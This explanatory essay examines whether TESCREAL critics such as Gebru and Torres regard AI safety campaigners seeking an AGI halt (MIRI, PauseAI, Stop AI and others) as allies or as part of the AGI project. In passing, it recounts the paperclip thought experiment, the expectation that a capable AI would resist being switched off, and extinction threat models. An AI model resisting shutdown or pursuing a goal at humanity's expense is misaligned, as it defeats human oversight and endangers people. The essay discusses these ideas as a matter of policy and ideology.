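# Do TESCREAL critics see safety advocates who want to halt AGI as allies or as part of the AGI project?

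## The TESCREAL critique and the campaigns to stop AGI

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies that they argue drive the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI): transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They place the AI safety movement in the same family. Its researchers, funders and campaigners are mainly concerned that advanced AI could cause catastrophe or human extinction. Since 2023 some of its best-known members have campaigned to stop the development of AGI, or of the more powerful systems they expect to follow it. Gebru and Torres also want the race to AGI to end, so critics of the movement have had to decide how to regard people who make the same demand for different reasons.

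### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

AGI usually means an AI system that can do most of the mental work people can do, but the people who build and study AI have not agreed on a definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* notes. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Superintelligence, or ASI, means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Campaigners sometimes use the two terms loosely, but a law against superintelligence would, on its face, leave companies free to build AGI.

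Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers, or humanity, intend. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, illustrates how this could fail with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a powerful AI with the single goal of making paperclips eliminates human beings in the process. Nobody in the story wants that outcome, which results from giving a very capable system a badly chosen goal. Many people in AI safety expect that a sufficiently capable system would also resist being switched off.

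Gebru and Torres use "safety" differently. They say engineers show that a system is safe by testing it on the task they built it for. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do anything at all, so trying to build one is unsafe from the start. Gebru and Torres recommend "well-scoped" systems, each with a defined purpose.

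### The seven ideologies and their critics

Torres proposed the acronym in 2023 while writing a paper with Gebru, as a way to avoid repeating a string of long names. They introduced it to a general audience that June in Truthdig, with *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The essayist Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, rejects much of what Torres makes of the concept but describes the seven components in fairly similar terms:

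- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to overcome human limits, with aims such as indefinitely long life, new senses and far greater intelligence.
- Extropianism was the first organised form of modern transhumanism, libertarian in its politics and active from the late 1980s.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation of a "Singularity", a point at which technological change, perhaps through self-improving AI, outruns human comprehension.
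- Cosmism, in the modern version that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel promotes, extends the transhumanist programme from humanity to the universe as a whole.
- Rationalism here means the community around the website LessWrong, which looks for methods of forming true beliefs and making good decisions. It is not the older philosophical doctrine of that name.
- Effective altruism is a community that uses reason and evidence to find the ways of doing the most good.
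- Longtermism is the view that influencing the far future for the better is a key moral priority of the present.

Two further terms recur throughout the dispute. A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans that biological or digital alteration has changed too much to count as human in the ordinary sense. An existential risk, in Bostrom's sense, is a threat of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The two camps interpret this loss of potential differently. Brennan gives the example of a lasting dystopia like the one in *1984*, while Torres takes the phrase to cover any event that would prevent a posthuman utopia among the stars.

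Gebru is a former Google researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres told Tom Midlane, in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, that they had been a longtermist before the word existed and had worked as a research assistant for the futurist Ray Kurzweil. They said they first criticised longtermism in public at the end of 2019, after some months at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. The journal *First Monday* published Gebru and Torres's joint paper in April 2024. Its central claim, according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that the ideas behind much of the drive towards AGI are rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

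Other critics, most prominently the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, did not coin the term but use the argument or reach similar conclusions. Some academic work rejects AGI as a goal on different grounds. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), a group that includes the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, argue that the emphasis on AGI undermines researchers' ability to give well-motivated answers about what the field should pursue. Not everyone who objects to the focus on speculative risks wants a halt. Stanford Critical AI's *Stanford, are you awake?* says that talk of superintelligence and catastrophe draws attention away from surveillance, militarisation and hidden labour, but is "not calling for a ban, a moratorium, or a return to analog".

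Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats the bundle as monolithic. An effective altruist may accept the case for worrying about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman or settling other galaxies. Brennan grants that the concept identifies assumptions shared by people who disagree fiercely about AI, such as that the future will become very strange very quickly. But if the objection is right, belonging to one of the seven communities is weak evidence of what a particular campaigner believes, and anyone judging halt advocates has to look at them individually.

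### The campaigns and their demands

For most of its history the AI safety movement worked with laboratories, research centres and officials. Public campaigning grew after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit whose leaders include the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI went further in October 2025, when it launched a statement against superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the initial signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Members of this broad coalition interpret the statement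 differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by The Decoder, says that it is not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have the most detailed scheme. Their book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would forbid signatories to develop superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, the draft would also forbid the steps that lead towards it. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computing effort, and put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16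 of Nvidia's H100 processors under international monitoring. A closely related proposal from MIRI's technical governance team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications available.

PauseAI is a network of local groups that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023. It holds lawful protests and lobbies for a treaty. PauseAI (2024) proposed an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs and deployments. The agency would not oversee narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes, two of the network's organisers, call the pause a means rather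 than an end and say they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. They speak for the international body. PauseAI US, led by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation.

ControlAI tries to persuade legislators and does not organise demonstrations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls this an "inside game" and traces ControlAI to Conjecture, an AI start-up that Connor Leahy runs. ControlAI reports that more than 110 British lawmakers have joined a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada asks the Canadian government to negotiate an international prohibition.

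David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, launched Evitable in 2025 to organise the public. In the launch post, *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger argues that the barriers to stopping are "political, not technical". Evitable uses the same idea as a slogan. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger has called for enforceable international limits on AI capabilities and suggested that the surest way to halt the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips.

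Stop AI, founded in 2024, is the most radical of the groups and practises civil disobedience. Its written proposal calls for governments to shut down work on general-purpose models, destroy the existing ones and permanently ban new ones. Stop AI proposes an initial ceiling of 10²⁵ operations, roughly the number used for GPT-4, and then recommends lowering it to 10¹², which an ordinary laptop performs in seconds. The proposal also includes many demands about present harms, such as bans on AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and on the use of AI in mass surveillance. The group's stated target has varied. The proposal is directed at AGI, Morgan reports an aim of banning both AGI and ASI, and the description that Stop AI (2026) pinned to its Bluesky page in January mentions only superintelligence.

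Unlike a permanent ban, a conditional halt would let AGI development resume once stated conditions, such as proven safety, are met. Based on their current wording, the groups divide as follows.

| Group | Demand in its own words | Kind of halt |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Prevent superintelligence "under present conditions" (If Anyone Builds It) | Conditional |
| Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it (The Decoder) | Conditional |
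| PauseAI | No superintelligence "until or unless we know how to keep them safe and under control" (da Rui and Fournes) | Conditional |
| ControlAI | A regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI" (ControlAI) | Prohibition; the demand sets no end point |
| Evitable | "Put an end to the reckless race to develop superintelligence" (Evitable) | Not specified |
| Stop AI | "A permanent global ban on the development of artificial super intelligence" (Stop AI) | Permanent |

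The line between the two kinds of halt is less firm than it appears in the table. PauseAI (2025) calls for a "temporary" pause, but acknowledges in the same proposal that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, in which case "we should never allow training of such systems". Stop AI argues that no experiment could ever show that an AGI will stay safe forever, and concludes that nobody should build one. On safety, the two groups apply much the same principle but differ in their predictions about whether anyone can meet the condition. Even with proof of safety, Stop AI would still object, because it believes that "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence". PauseAI also sets a second condition, that even controllable AI would need strong democratic control before anyone deployed it.

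In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for both kinds of halt, announcing legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and renewing a call for a pause on advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

### Convert, wing of the movement or tactical ally

The two camps' stated positions have moved close together. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to abandon AGI for well-scoped systems, and Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent. The proposals to halt AGI mostly exempt narrow tools. PauseAI exempts medical image recognition, and the MIRI-linked draft treaty allows special permission for self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Either programme could permit an AI system with one defined and testable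 job.

Halt advocates and TESCREAL critics have different reasons for opposing AGI. Halt advocates mainly fear that a future system might kill everyone. Gebru and Torres object that companies pursuing AGI already exploit workers, use up resources, centralise power and release products that nobody can properly test, and that this harms marginalised groups most. Gebru and Torres also argue that companies use the language of safety to escape responsibility for these harms. A halt that left today's chatbots on sale would address the fear of extinction but do little about the present harms. Stop AI's proposal, which would also destroy existing models, comes much nearer to addressing both.

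A critic can reach one of three verdicts about a safety advocate who demands a halt to AGI. One is that the advocate is a convert who once wanted the technological utopia and has given it up. Supporting this verdict takes evidence of the advocate's final aims, and the wording of the demand is not enough. An advocate may want a long pause in order to reach a posthuman future safely, or may have no such hope and ask for the same pause because a conditional demand attracts more signatures.

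A much harsher verdict is that the advocate belongs to a wing of the same movement, one that generates hype for AI by fearing it. Torres took roughly this position in the 2023 Truthdig article, which put Yudkowsky among the "doomers" and FLI among the "moderates" of a single TESCREAL community that also included accelerationists. This verdict combines two claims. The first is that the advocate belongs to the movement, which depends on their ideas, past and connections. The second is that warnings of extinction make AI seem powerful and so help the companies that build it. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a campaigner with deep roots in Rationalism might do the industry real damage.

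Finally, critics could treat safety advocates as tactical allies, working with them for a shared demand despite disagreeing about reasons or final aims. Critics could do this while still regarding the advocates as TESCREALists, but the advocates would also have to agree. Da Rui and Fournes want PauseAI's movement to stay focused on catastrophic risk, are wary of what they call the "anti-AI space", and refuse alliances with anyone they expect to foster violence or use tactics that undermine their longer-term objectives.

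## What the founding paper implies about people who want AGI stopped

Gebru and Torres's paper in *First Monday* is mainly about the people who are building AGI. DAIR, Gebru's institute, introduces it by asking how AGI became "a dominant goal in AI" and what motivates efforts to build it. The argument applies only indirectly to people who want AGI stopped. If a set of utopian ideas started the race to build AGI, and the AI safety movement shares those ideas, then a safety advocate who turns against the race may still hold them. Whether this follows depends on how Gebru and Torres connect the ideas to the race, and on what they count as sharing them.

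### From eugenics to AGI

The historical argument starts with eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling heredity. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of it. In the first half of the twentieth century, eugenicists in Britain and the United States tried to change the population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so, sometimes through forced sterilisation. The second wave came later, when genetic engineering and related technologies raised the possibility of redesigning people directly, and Gebru and Torres treat transhumanism as part of it. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves. He was a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society and also popularised the word "transhumanism", which Globaia dates to 1957 in its notes on the paper. Gebru and Torres emphasised this connection early on. Their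 2023 public discussion, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, was part of a series on eugenics in the twenty-first century.

In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym? Read This*, an essay cross-posted to LessWrong, Torres (2026) traces the path from transhumanism to AGI through particular people. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both took part in the Extropian movement. Yudkowsky went on to found Rationalism, and effective altruism grew out of it. Longtermism then took shape within those two communities. Goertzel, who once worked for Yudkowsky's institute, popularised the term "AGI" after getting it from a former employee, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started a conference called the Singularity Summit, which Torres says enabled DeepMind to get its initial funding from Thiel.

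Torres's encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL* explains why these people wanted AGI at all. It describes a philosophy in which advanced technology creates posthumans who spread through the universe. On this view, a superintelligent AGI could take over designing this utopia, which would probably be out of reach without it, so humanity must build AGI as fast as it can while making sure that its builders can control it.

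A history of this kind can show where a goal came from, but an idea with bad origins may still be sound, and people may hold it without knowing or sharing the views of those who first held it. Gebru and Torres therefore go further and argue that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. That claim needs evidence about people in the movement today. One LessWrong reader complained that Torres's 2026 essay repeats these accusations without sources, although it documents the history at length. Torres says in the essay that it does not cover why the worldview is dangerous, and refers readers to other work for the historical evidence.

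According to Globaia's notes, many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies, and not everyone associated with one of them believes everything the paper describes. The paper's argument is about the ideologies behind the race, and it doesn't imply that every AI researcher or campaigner against AGI holds all of these beliefs.

### What the paper says about safety

Gebru and Torres call the promise of an AGI utopia and the warning of an AGI apocalypse two sides of the same coin, as Jaiswal's summary shows. A machine able to cure every disease and settle other galaxies would also be able to kill everyone if it had the wrong goals. People who expect utopia and people who expect apocalypse disagree about the outcome, but they agree that such a machine is possible, that it may arrive soon, and that little else matters as much.

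The comparison with a coin fits a longtermist who both wants and fears AGI, since that person has a great deal to gain if it goes right and stands to lose both humanity and the future paradise if it goes wrong. It does not fit everyone who fears AGI. Some people may agree with the utopians that such a powerful machine is possible but not want the posthuman future it might bring, and the comparison does not distinguish them from the utopians.

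The passages about safety research criticize people who accept AGI as a goal. Gebru and Torres write that researchers are working to create "safe AGI" without "seriously questioning whether such a system can and should be built". They also accuse companies building AGI of hiding behind the language of safety. For instance, a company might describe a chatbot as a step towards a system that will help all of humanity, which would draw attention away from the workers who labelled its data or the people its errors have hurt. Alignment research can have the same effect if it lets the company present the whole enterprise as responsible.

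Neither criticism applies easily to halt advocates. Someone who demands a ban is questioning whether anyone should build AGI, which is what Gebru and Torres accuse safety researchers of failing to do. Campaigners who have no product also can't be escaping responsibility for one, although a company could still use their warnings. A critic who counts halt advocates as part of the AGI project has to rely on the history, the shared predictions, or evidence about what the advocates hope will happen later.

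### Why well-scoped systems matter for a halt

The paper ends by recommending well-scoped systems. For example, a team building a system to transcribe speech in one language can collect recordings that vary by region, age group and background noise, measure the errors for each, and state the conditions under which the system should not be used. No such list of conditions exists for AGI, because its makers intend it to do whatever people can do.

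Companies test general-purpose models on large collections of tasks, and the results are informative about those tasks. But a model that has passed a thousand tests may still fail in a use that nobody thought to test, and if a system has no stated purpose, nobody can say when the list of uses is complete. This applies to chatbots already on sale as well as to a future AGI.

Most of the campaigns would let development resume once someone had shown how to keep superintelligence safe. If Gebru and Torres are right about testing, nobody could meet that condition while the system remained undefined, so the temporary halt would in practice continue indefinitely. An alignment researcher might answer that safety does not require testing every task, and that it might be enough to prove something narrower, such as that the system will always accept correction. The engineering argument does not rule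 out such a proof. But the alignment researcher would still be looking for a way to make AGI acceptable, whereas Gebru and Torres recommend that people build something else.

The paper's history of eugenics and its argument that general systems are untestable support each other, but a reader could accept either one without the other. A halt advocate could therefore adopt the paper's recommendation in full without accepting its account of eugenics.

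### The quarrel with the accelerationists

Torres addressed supporters of a ban more directly in December 2023, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Torres argues that effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement the physicist Guillaume Verdon started under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, is in a "family dispute" with the longtermist wing of effective altruism. OpenAI's board had just fired Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within a week, and many journalists explained the episode as a fight between effective altruists, who wanted to slow AI down, and accelerationists, who wanted to speed it up.

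The essay describes how longtermists and accelerationists disagree. Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at or near zero, while many longtermists think a badly designed AGI would kill everyone by default. Longtermists therefore want governments to regulate AGI, whereas most accelerationists are libertarians who trust competition to produce enough good AGIs to hold back a dangerous one. The two sides also have different goals for the future. Longtermists want to maximise value, which may mean the total amount of pleasurable experience in the universe, and Verdon wants civilisation to capture as much energy as possible.

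Torres thinks these differences matter less than what the two sides share. Both want civilisation to grow, settle space and climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. Both hope consciousness will spread to the stars and accept that its carriers may no longer be biological humans. On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres says, accelerationism and effective altruism would be about an inch apart, and both would be about three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as worker exploitation and algorithmic bias.

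According to Torres, longtermists believe that research on AI capabilities is running ahead of research on alignment, and they want to slow the first until the second catches up. The essay presents Yudkowsky's call for a "ban" and other people's calls for a "pause" as ways to buy time for this. Torres concludes that "doomers" and accelerationists are variants of one movement and that both are "equally dangerous in their own ways".

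The evidence for this is uneven. Two of the people Torres quotes were speaking for the doomers. Rob Bensinger of MIRI remarked that someone who is e/acc about everything except a few dangerous technologies, including weapons and AI-enabled warfare, is what people call a "doomer". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, claimed to be both a doomer and "basically e/acc on literally everything except" trying to build human-level AI. Their remarks show that some people who fear AGI are enthusiastic about most other technology, but someone can be enthusiastic about nuclear power or new medicines without wanting to replace humanity with posthumans. For that part of the vision, Torres relies mostly on Bostrom and the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, whose books and papers set out longtermist ideas rather than argue for a halt.

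The essay also dates from a time when PauseAI was less than a year old and Stop AI did not yet exist. The idea that people want a ban so that alignment research can catch up fits a conditional halt, but it cannot explain a permanent ban, which would leave that research nothing to catch up with.

Torres groups people by the distant future they hope for, and by that measure Yudkowsky and Verdon may well belong close together. Grouping people by what they want governments to do about AGI next year would put Yudkowsky close to Torres and both of them far from Verdon. Policy is the more useful measure for deciding whom to join in a campaign, but hopes for the distant future become important if the campaign succeeds and its members have to decide whether the halt should ever end.

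### Brennan's objections

Brennan posted *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2024, shortly after the paper came out. Brennan argues that Torres tends to treat the bundle as monolithic because Torres confuses what people believe with the premises behind their conversations.

In the essay's analogy, a medieval peasant listening to American Republicans and Democrats would notice that they agree about a great deal: citizens should vote for their leaders, they may criticise those in power, and the same laws should apply to everyone. The peasant could usefully call these shared views "liberal democracy", but the term would be a poor guide to how either party would govern. Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label works in much the same way for Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects the result to wipe out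 humanity. Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. They can have this argument only because both think AI is one of the technologies that will decide the course of the future.

Brennan concedes more here than the analogy suggests. The essay lists the assumption that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. The word "should" makes this a goal, and it is close to the one Torres attributes to the whole movement. Brennan and Torres therefore agree on much of the substance about these two men. They disagree about whether the same is true of the many people who worry about AI and have never shown any interest in spreading across the stars.

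Brennan also argues that the quarrel is largely about facts. Torres emphasises the longtermist view that an AGI catastrophe would be terrible chiefly because trillions of future people would never be born. But someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years has reason enough to be alarmed by the deaths of people alive today, while someone who thinks this is very unlikely will worry more about climate change. As Brennan puts it, "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." This is a strong point about halt advocates' motives, because it gives them a reason to campaign that does not depend on longtermism. It is weaker as a reply to the historical argument, since Gebru and Torres could say that the same ideologies led people to think the catastrophe likely.

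A further objection concerns enforcement. Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for supporting a hypothetical treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing dangerous AI, even at the risk of nuclear war. Brennan asks how anyone would enforce the moratorium that Torres supports without some threat of force. Governments enforce many agreements through inspections, export controls and sanctions, which might be enough against a company or a small state. These would be less reliable against a nuclear power determined to continue, and in that case Torres faces the same difficulty as Yudkowsky.

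Brennan also quotes Torres's call to "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Taken literally, this is a far broader halt than anything MIRI or PauseAI proposes, and Brennan points out how it would harm people who depend on medical technology. Brennan allows that Torres may have overstated the position. Brennan concludes that the two sides differ "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". That is too strong, since they also disagree about how likely the catastrophe is, but it focuses on people's aims, as does Torres's later reply.

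### Torres's narrower definition

Torres (2026) denies ever having claimed that everyone in the seven communities thinks alike. Some effective altruists are not longtermists, and Torres would not count some of them as TESCREALists. In the essay, Torres uses the acronym in two ways. The first is to name the ideologies that anyone must mention to explain the race to superintelligence, and Torres challenges critics such as the philosopher Seth Lazar to explain it while leaving any of the seven out. The second is to pick out people who endorse a "posthuman eschatology", Torres's term for the belief that we ought to create one or more new posthuman species.

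The second use determines who counts as a member. Torres calls the whole outlook the "Silicon Valley worldview" and holds that anyone who does not endorse its posthuman goal is not part of the TESCREAL movement. Torres adds that this interpretation "may differ from Gebru's". The caution is important because people often discuss the critique as though its two originators had agreed on one rule for membership.

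The definition addresses Brennan's complaint about individuals, because it excludes an effective altruist who fears AI and does not want a posthuman future. But Torres still says that all TESCREALists share "more or less the exact same vision of the future". If sharing the vision is a condition of membership, that statement is close to true by definition, and it doesn't show how many effective altruists or Rationalists hold the vision. Anyone who wants to apply the label to a particular campaigner has to find out what that campaigner wants.

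Torres sometimes assumes that people are transhumanists without showing it. Torres writes in the essay that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that many don't say so because they take it for granted, as most people take it for granted that the Earth is round. A LessWrong reader guessed that the figure was 5 to 10 per cent of adults in the area and less than 20 per cent of employees at technology companies. Neither offers a survey. Without one, a person's silence about posthumans is poor evidence of their views, because someone who takes transhumanism for granted and someone who has never thought about it would probably both be silent.

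Torres also defends putting doomers and accelerationists under one label. Torres says Yudkowsky is "not anti-ASI" and wants to build it as soon as researchers have solved alignment. Much of the essay describes an imaginary Silicon Valley party where more than a dozen guests, based on real people, talk about the future. One of them, Eli, wants to pause research so that safety work can catch up. Everyone at the party believes that humanity should build superintelligence eventually, so the essay barely discusses people who want a permanent ban.

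Other readers objected to the word itself. One suggested calling these people "posthumanists", which is easier to understand. Torres replied that the word already has a quite different meaning among academics, some of whom have described Torres as a "critical posthumanist". Torres also accepts that "TESCREAL" is to some extent a term of abuse, because Gebru and Torres introduced it for people they regard as dangerous. The choice of test therefore matters, because calling a halt advocate a TESCREAList is an accusation, and the advocate can reasonably ask what would count as evidence against it.

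### Three tests of membership

The paper leaves room for three tests of whether someone is part of the AGI project. Its historical argument suggests asking where the person's ideas come from, and its account of posthuman utopia suggests asking what future the person wants. Its charge that talk of safety helps companies evade accountability suggests asking whom the person's words help. Gebru and Torres do not present these tests as alternatives. All three may give the same answer for a typical founder of an AGI company, but they can give different answers for someone who wants AGI halted.

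Clara, an invented campaigner, joined an effective altruism group at university, read Bostrom, and became convinced that the far future mattered more than anything else. She spent three years in alignment research and then left. Now she campaigns for a permanent ban on AGI and tells audiences that AGI would probably kill everyone.

Clara belongs to the movement if membership depends on where a person's ideas came from. She learned to think about extinction from the writers whom Gebru and Torres criticise, and she still uses their arguments. But applied strictly, this test would also include Torres, who was once a longtermist and worked for Kurzweil. A critic can avoid this by counting only the beliefs a person still holds, since Torres has rejected the movement's utopia. Clara still holds its prediction of doom, so the critic must then decide whether that prediction is enough to make her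 a member, and knowing where it came from doesn't answer that question.

Clara's aims probably put her outside the TESCREAL label. A permanent ban would block the paradise Torres describes, which AGI would create, so someone who still wanted that paradise would have little reason to demand a ban. Her demand is good evidence but not proof, because she might hope that genetic engineering or radical life extension will produce posthumans without AGI. Torres counts biological posthumans as posthumans, so Clara would then meet the necessary condition in Torres's 2026 essay. But elsewhere in that essay, Torres ties the label to people who also hope to reach posthumanity by creating an "artificial God", and Clara would not qualify under that wording. A critic would need to ask her about human enhancement as well as AI.

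If Clara asked for a conditional halt instead, her demand would be much weaker evidence of her aims, since people with opposite hopes for the future can make the same demand. Judging her by her aims would then depend on what else she had said about the future she wants.

Under the test by effect, Clara's beliefs don't matter. Her warnings could make AI look more powerful than it is and so help the companies that sell it, which is the hype charge. They could also persuade legislators to pass a ban that ended those companies' most ambitious projects. The effect may depend on whether she is speaking to investors or to a parliamentary committee. Torres's encyclopedia entry presents the TESCREAL framework as a study of the "root causes" of the AGI race and leaves its consequences for society to other critics. The history of the seven ideologies can't show what effect her warnings have, so a critic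 would have to find out what investors, officials and the public did after hearing people like Clara.

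## What halt advocates say they want in the end

In October 2025, Torres reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, the two best-known halt advocates. In the review, Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres argues that they want superintelligence later rather than never, and that they would accept the end of the human species if the right successors replaced it. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares have the same final goal as the people racing to build superintelligence now.

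### Torres's argument from aims

According to Torres, the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* means only that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence soon, though Torres expects most readers to take it as a warning never to build it. Torres had already described Yudkowsky's call for a ban as a way to buy time for alignment research, and reads his book with Nate Soares the same way. Once researchers knew how to control a superintelligence, Torres says, Yudkowsky and Soares would want one as quickly as possible because they would expect it to bring immortality, uploaded minds and the settlement of space.

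The argument also depends on what the authors mean by "humanity", which Torres says includes both our species and any posthumans descended from it. Humanity would then survive if our species created posthumans and disappeared. Torres thinks our species probably would disappear, because posthumans would have no use for it and would want the resources it consumed. On this view, an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill us, and even a controllable one would lead to our replacement.

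Torres agrees with the book that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone, although they do not think anyone is close to building one. But Torres wants a permanent ban, partly because they believe nobody could ever control such a system. They want the ban "because we love humanity" rather than to buy time for safety research.

This argument combines a claim about what Yudkowsky and Soares want with a prediction that, if they got it, posthumans would let our species die out. Quotations from the two men can support the claim but not the prediction.

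### Terminal and final extinction

Torres relies on a distinction from the academic literature on human extinction. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out, and final extinction happens when it dies out without leaving posthuman descendants. Someone can therefore sincerely oppose final extinction without objecting to terminal extinction, as long as successors exist by then.

| Outcome | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? |
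|---|---|---|
| A disaster kills everyone next year | Yes | Yes |
| Over several centuries everyone chooses to become posthuman | Yes | No |
| Posthumans take power and let the remaining humans die out | Yes | No |
| Posthumans and humans live side by side indefinitely | No | No |

Torres concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction. But the distinction between final extinction and other kinds does not separate a change everyone chose from one that posthumans forced on people who had refused it. Our species ends in both cases, but most people would judge them very differently.

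A year after the review, Torres (2026) addressed part of this difficulty in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* by describing a two-step agenda in which people first create or become posthumans, who then replace humanity. Torres calls accepting only the first step the "coexistence view" and accepting both the "replacement view". They concede that someone can hold the coexistence view in theory, but find it implausible that posthumans would keep a useless species around. That objection concerns how posthumans would behave, so a halt advocate who hopes for coexistence may be badly wrong about whether it could last without wanting our species to end.

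The distinction also doesn't quite capture what Yudkowsky fears. Suppose a superintelligence killed everyone and then spent billions of years making paperclips. Some people might call the machine humanity's successor, in which case there would be no final extinction. Yudkowsky would still consider that a catastrophe. In a passage Torres quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity should not "go extinct and be replaced by something bleak". They care about what the successor would value and experience, as well as whether there is one. This supports Torres's claim that the survival of *Homo sapiens* is not their ultimate concern. It also explains how they can want a posthuman future and still be serious about stopping the companies that are building AGI now.

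### What MIRI has published

Torres's clearest evidence about timing is a footnote to a 2024 MIRI report, which the Truthdig review quotes. In it, MIRI says that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic" and would waste a great deal of potential. MIRI wants humanity to build them, but only once people know how to do so safely. Torres contrasts this with a line from the book, "Humanity could still decide not to build it", which a reader could easily take as a hope that humanity never will.

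The footnote does not support everything Torres draws from it. Wanting smarter-than-human systems "someday" is very different from wanting them "as quickly as possible", and it does not imply wanting our species to disappear. A person could hope that such systems would cure diseases and otherwise leave people alone.

In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, under the heading "Shut it Down", MIRI said it aimed to convince the major powers to end the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. By then it had prioritised policy, communications and technical governance over technical alignment research. It would have had little reason to make that change if it wanted a halt mainly so that its own alignment work could catch up.

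According to another footnote, in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and Yudkowsky believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They would have people improve their own minds first, for example by uploading them to computers, and then leave alignment to the resulting "smarter (trans)humans".

This is stronger evidence for Torres's view than the remark about tragedy, because it makes transhumanism a stage in the plan. The halt would last until some people had become far more intelligent than anyone alive today, and those people would then work on making superintelligence safe. But it also suggests a long halt, since nobody can currently upload a human mind, and waiting until someone can might take longer than the lifetime of anyone now campaigning for a ban. Some kinds of enhancement, unlike uploading, would also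 leave a person recognisably human.

Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of dishonesty for leaving all this out of the book. Konstantinou, a more sympathetic reviewer, writes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that the two downplay their transhumanist commitments because they hope to build a coalition that can stop frontier AI now. A reader who joins such a coalition to keep human life roughly as it is would want to know that its leaders hope for something else.

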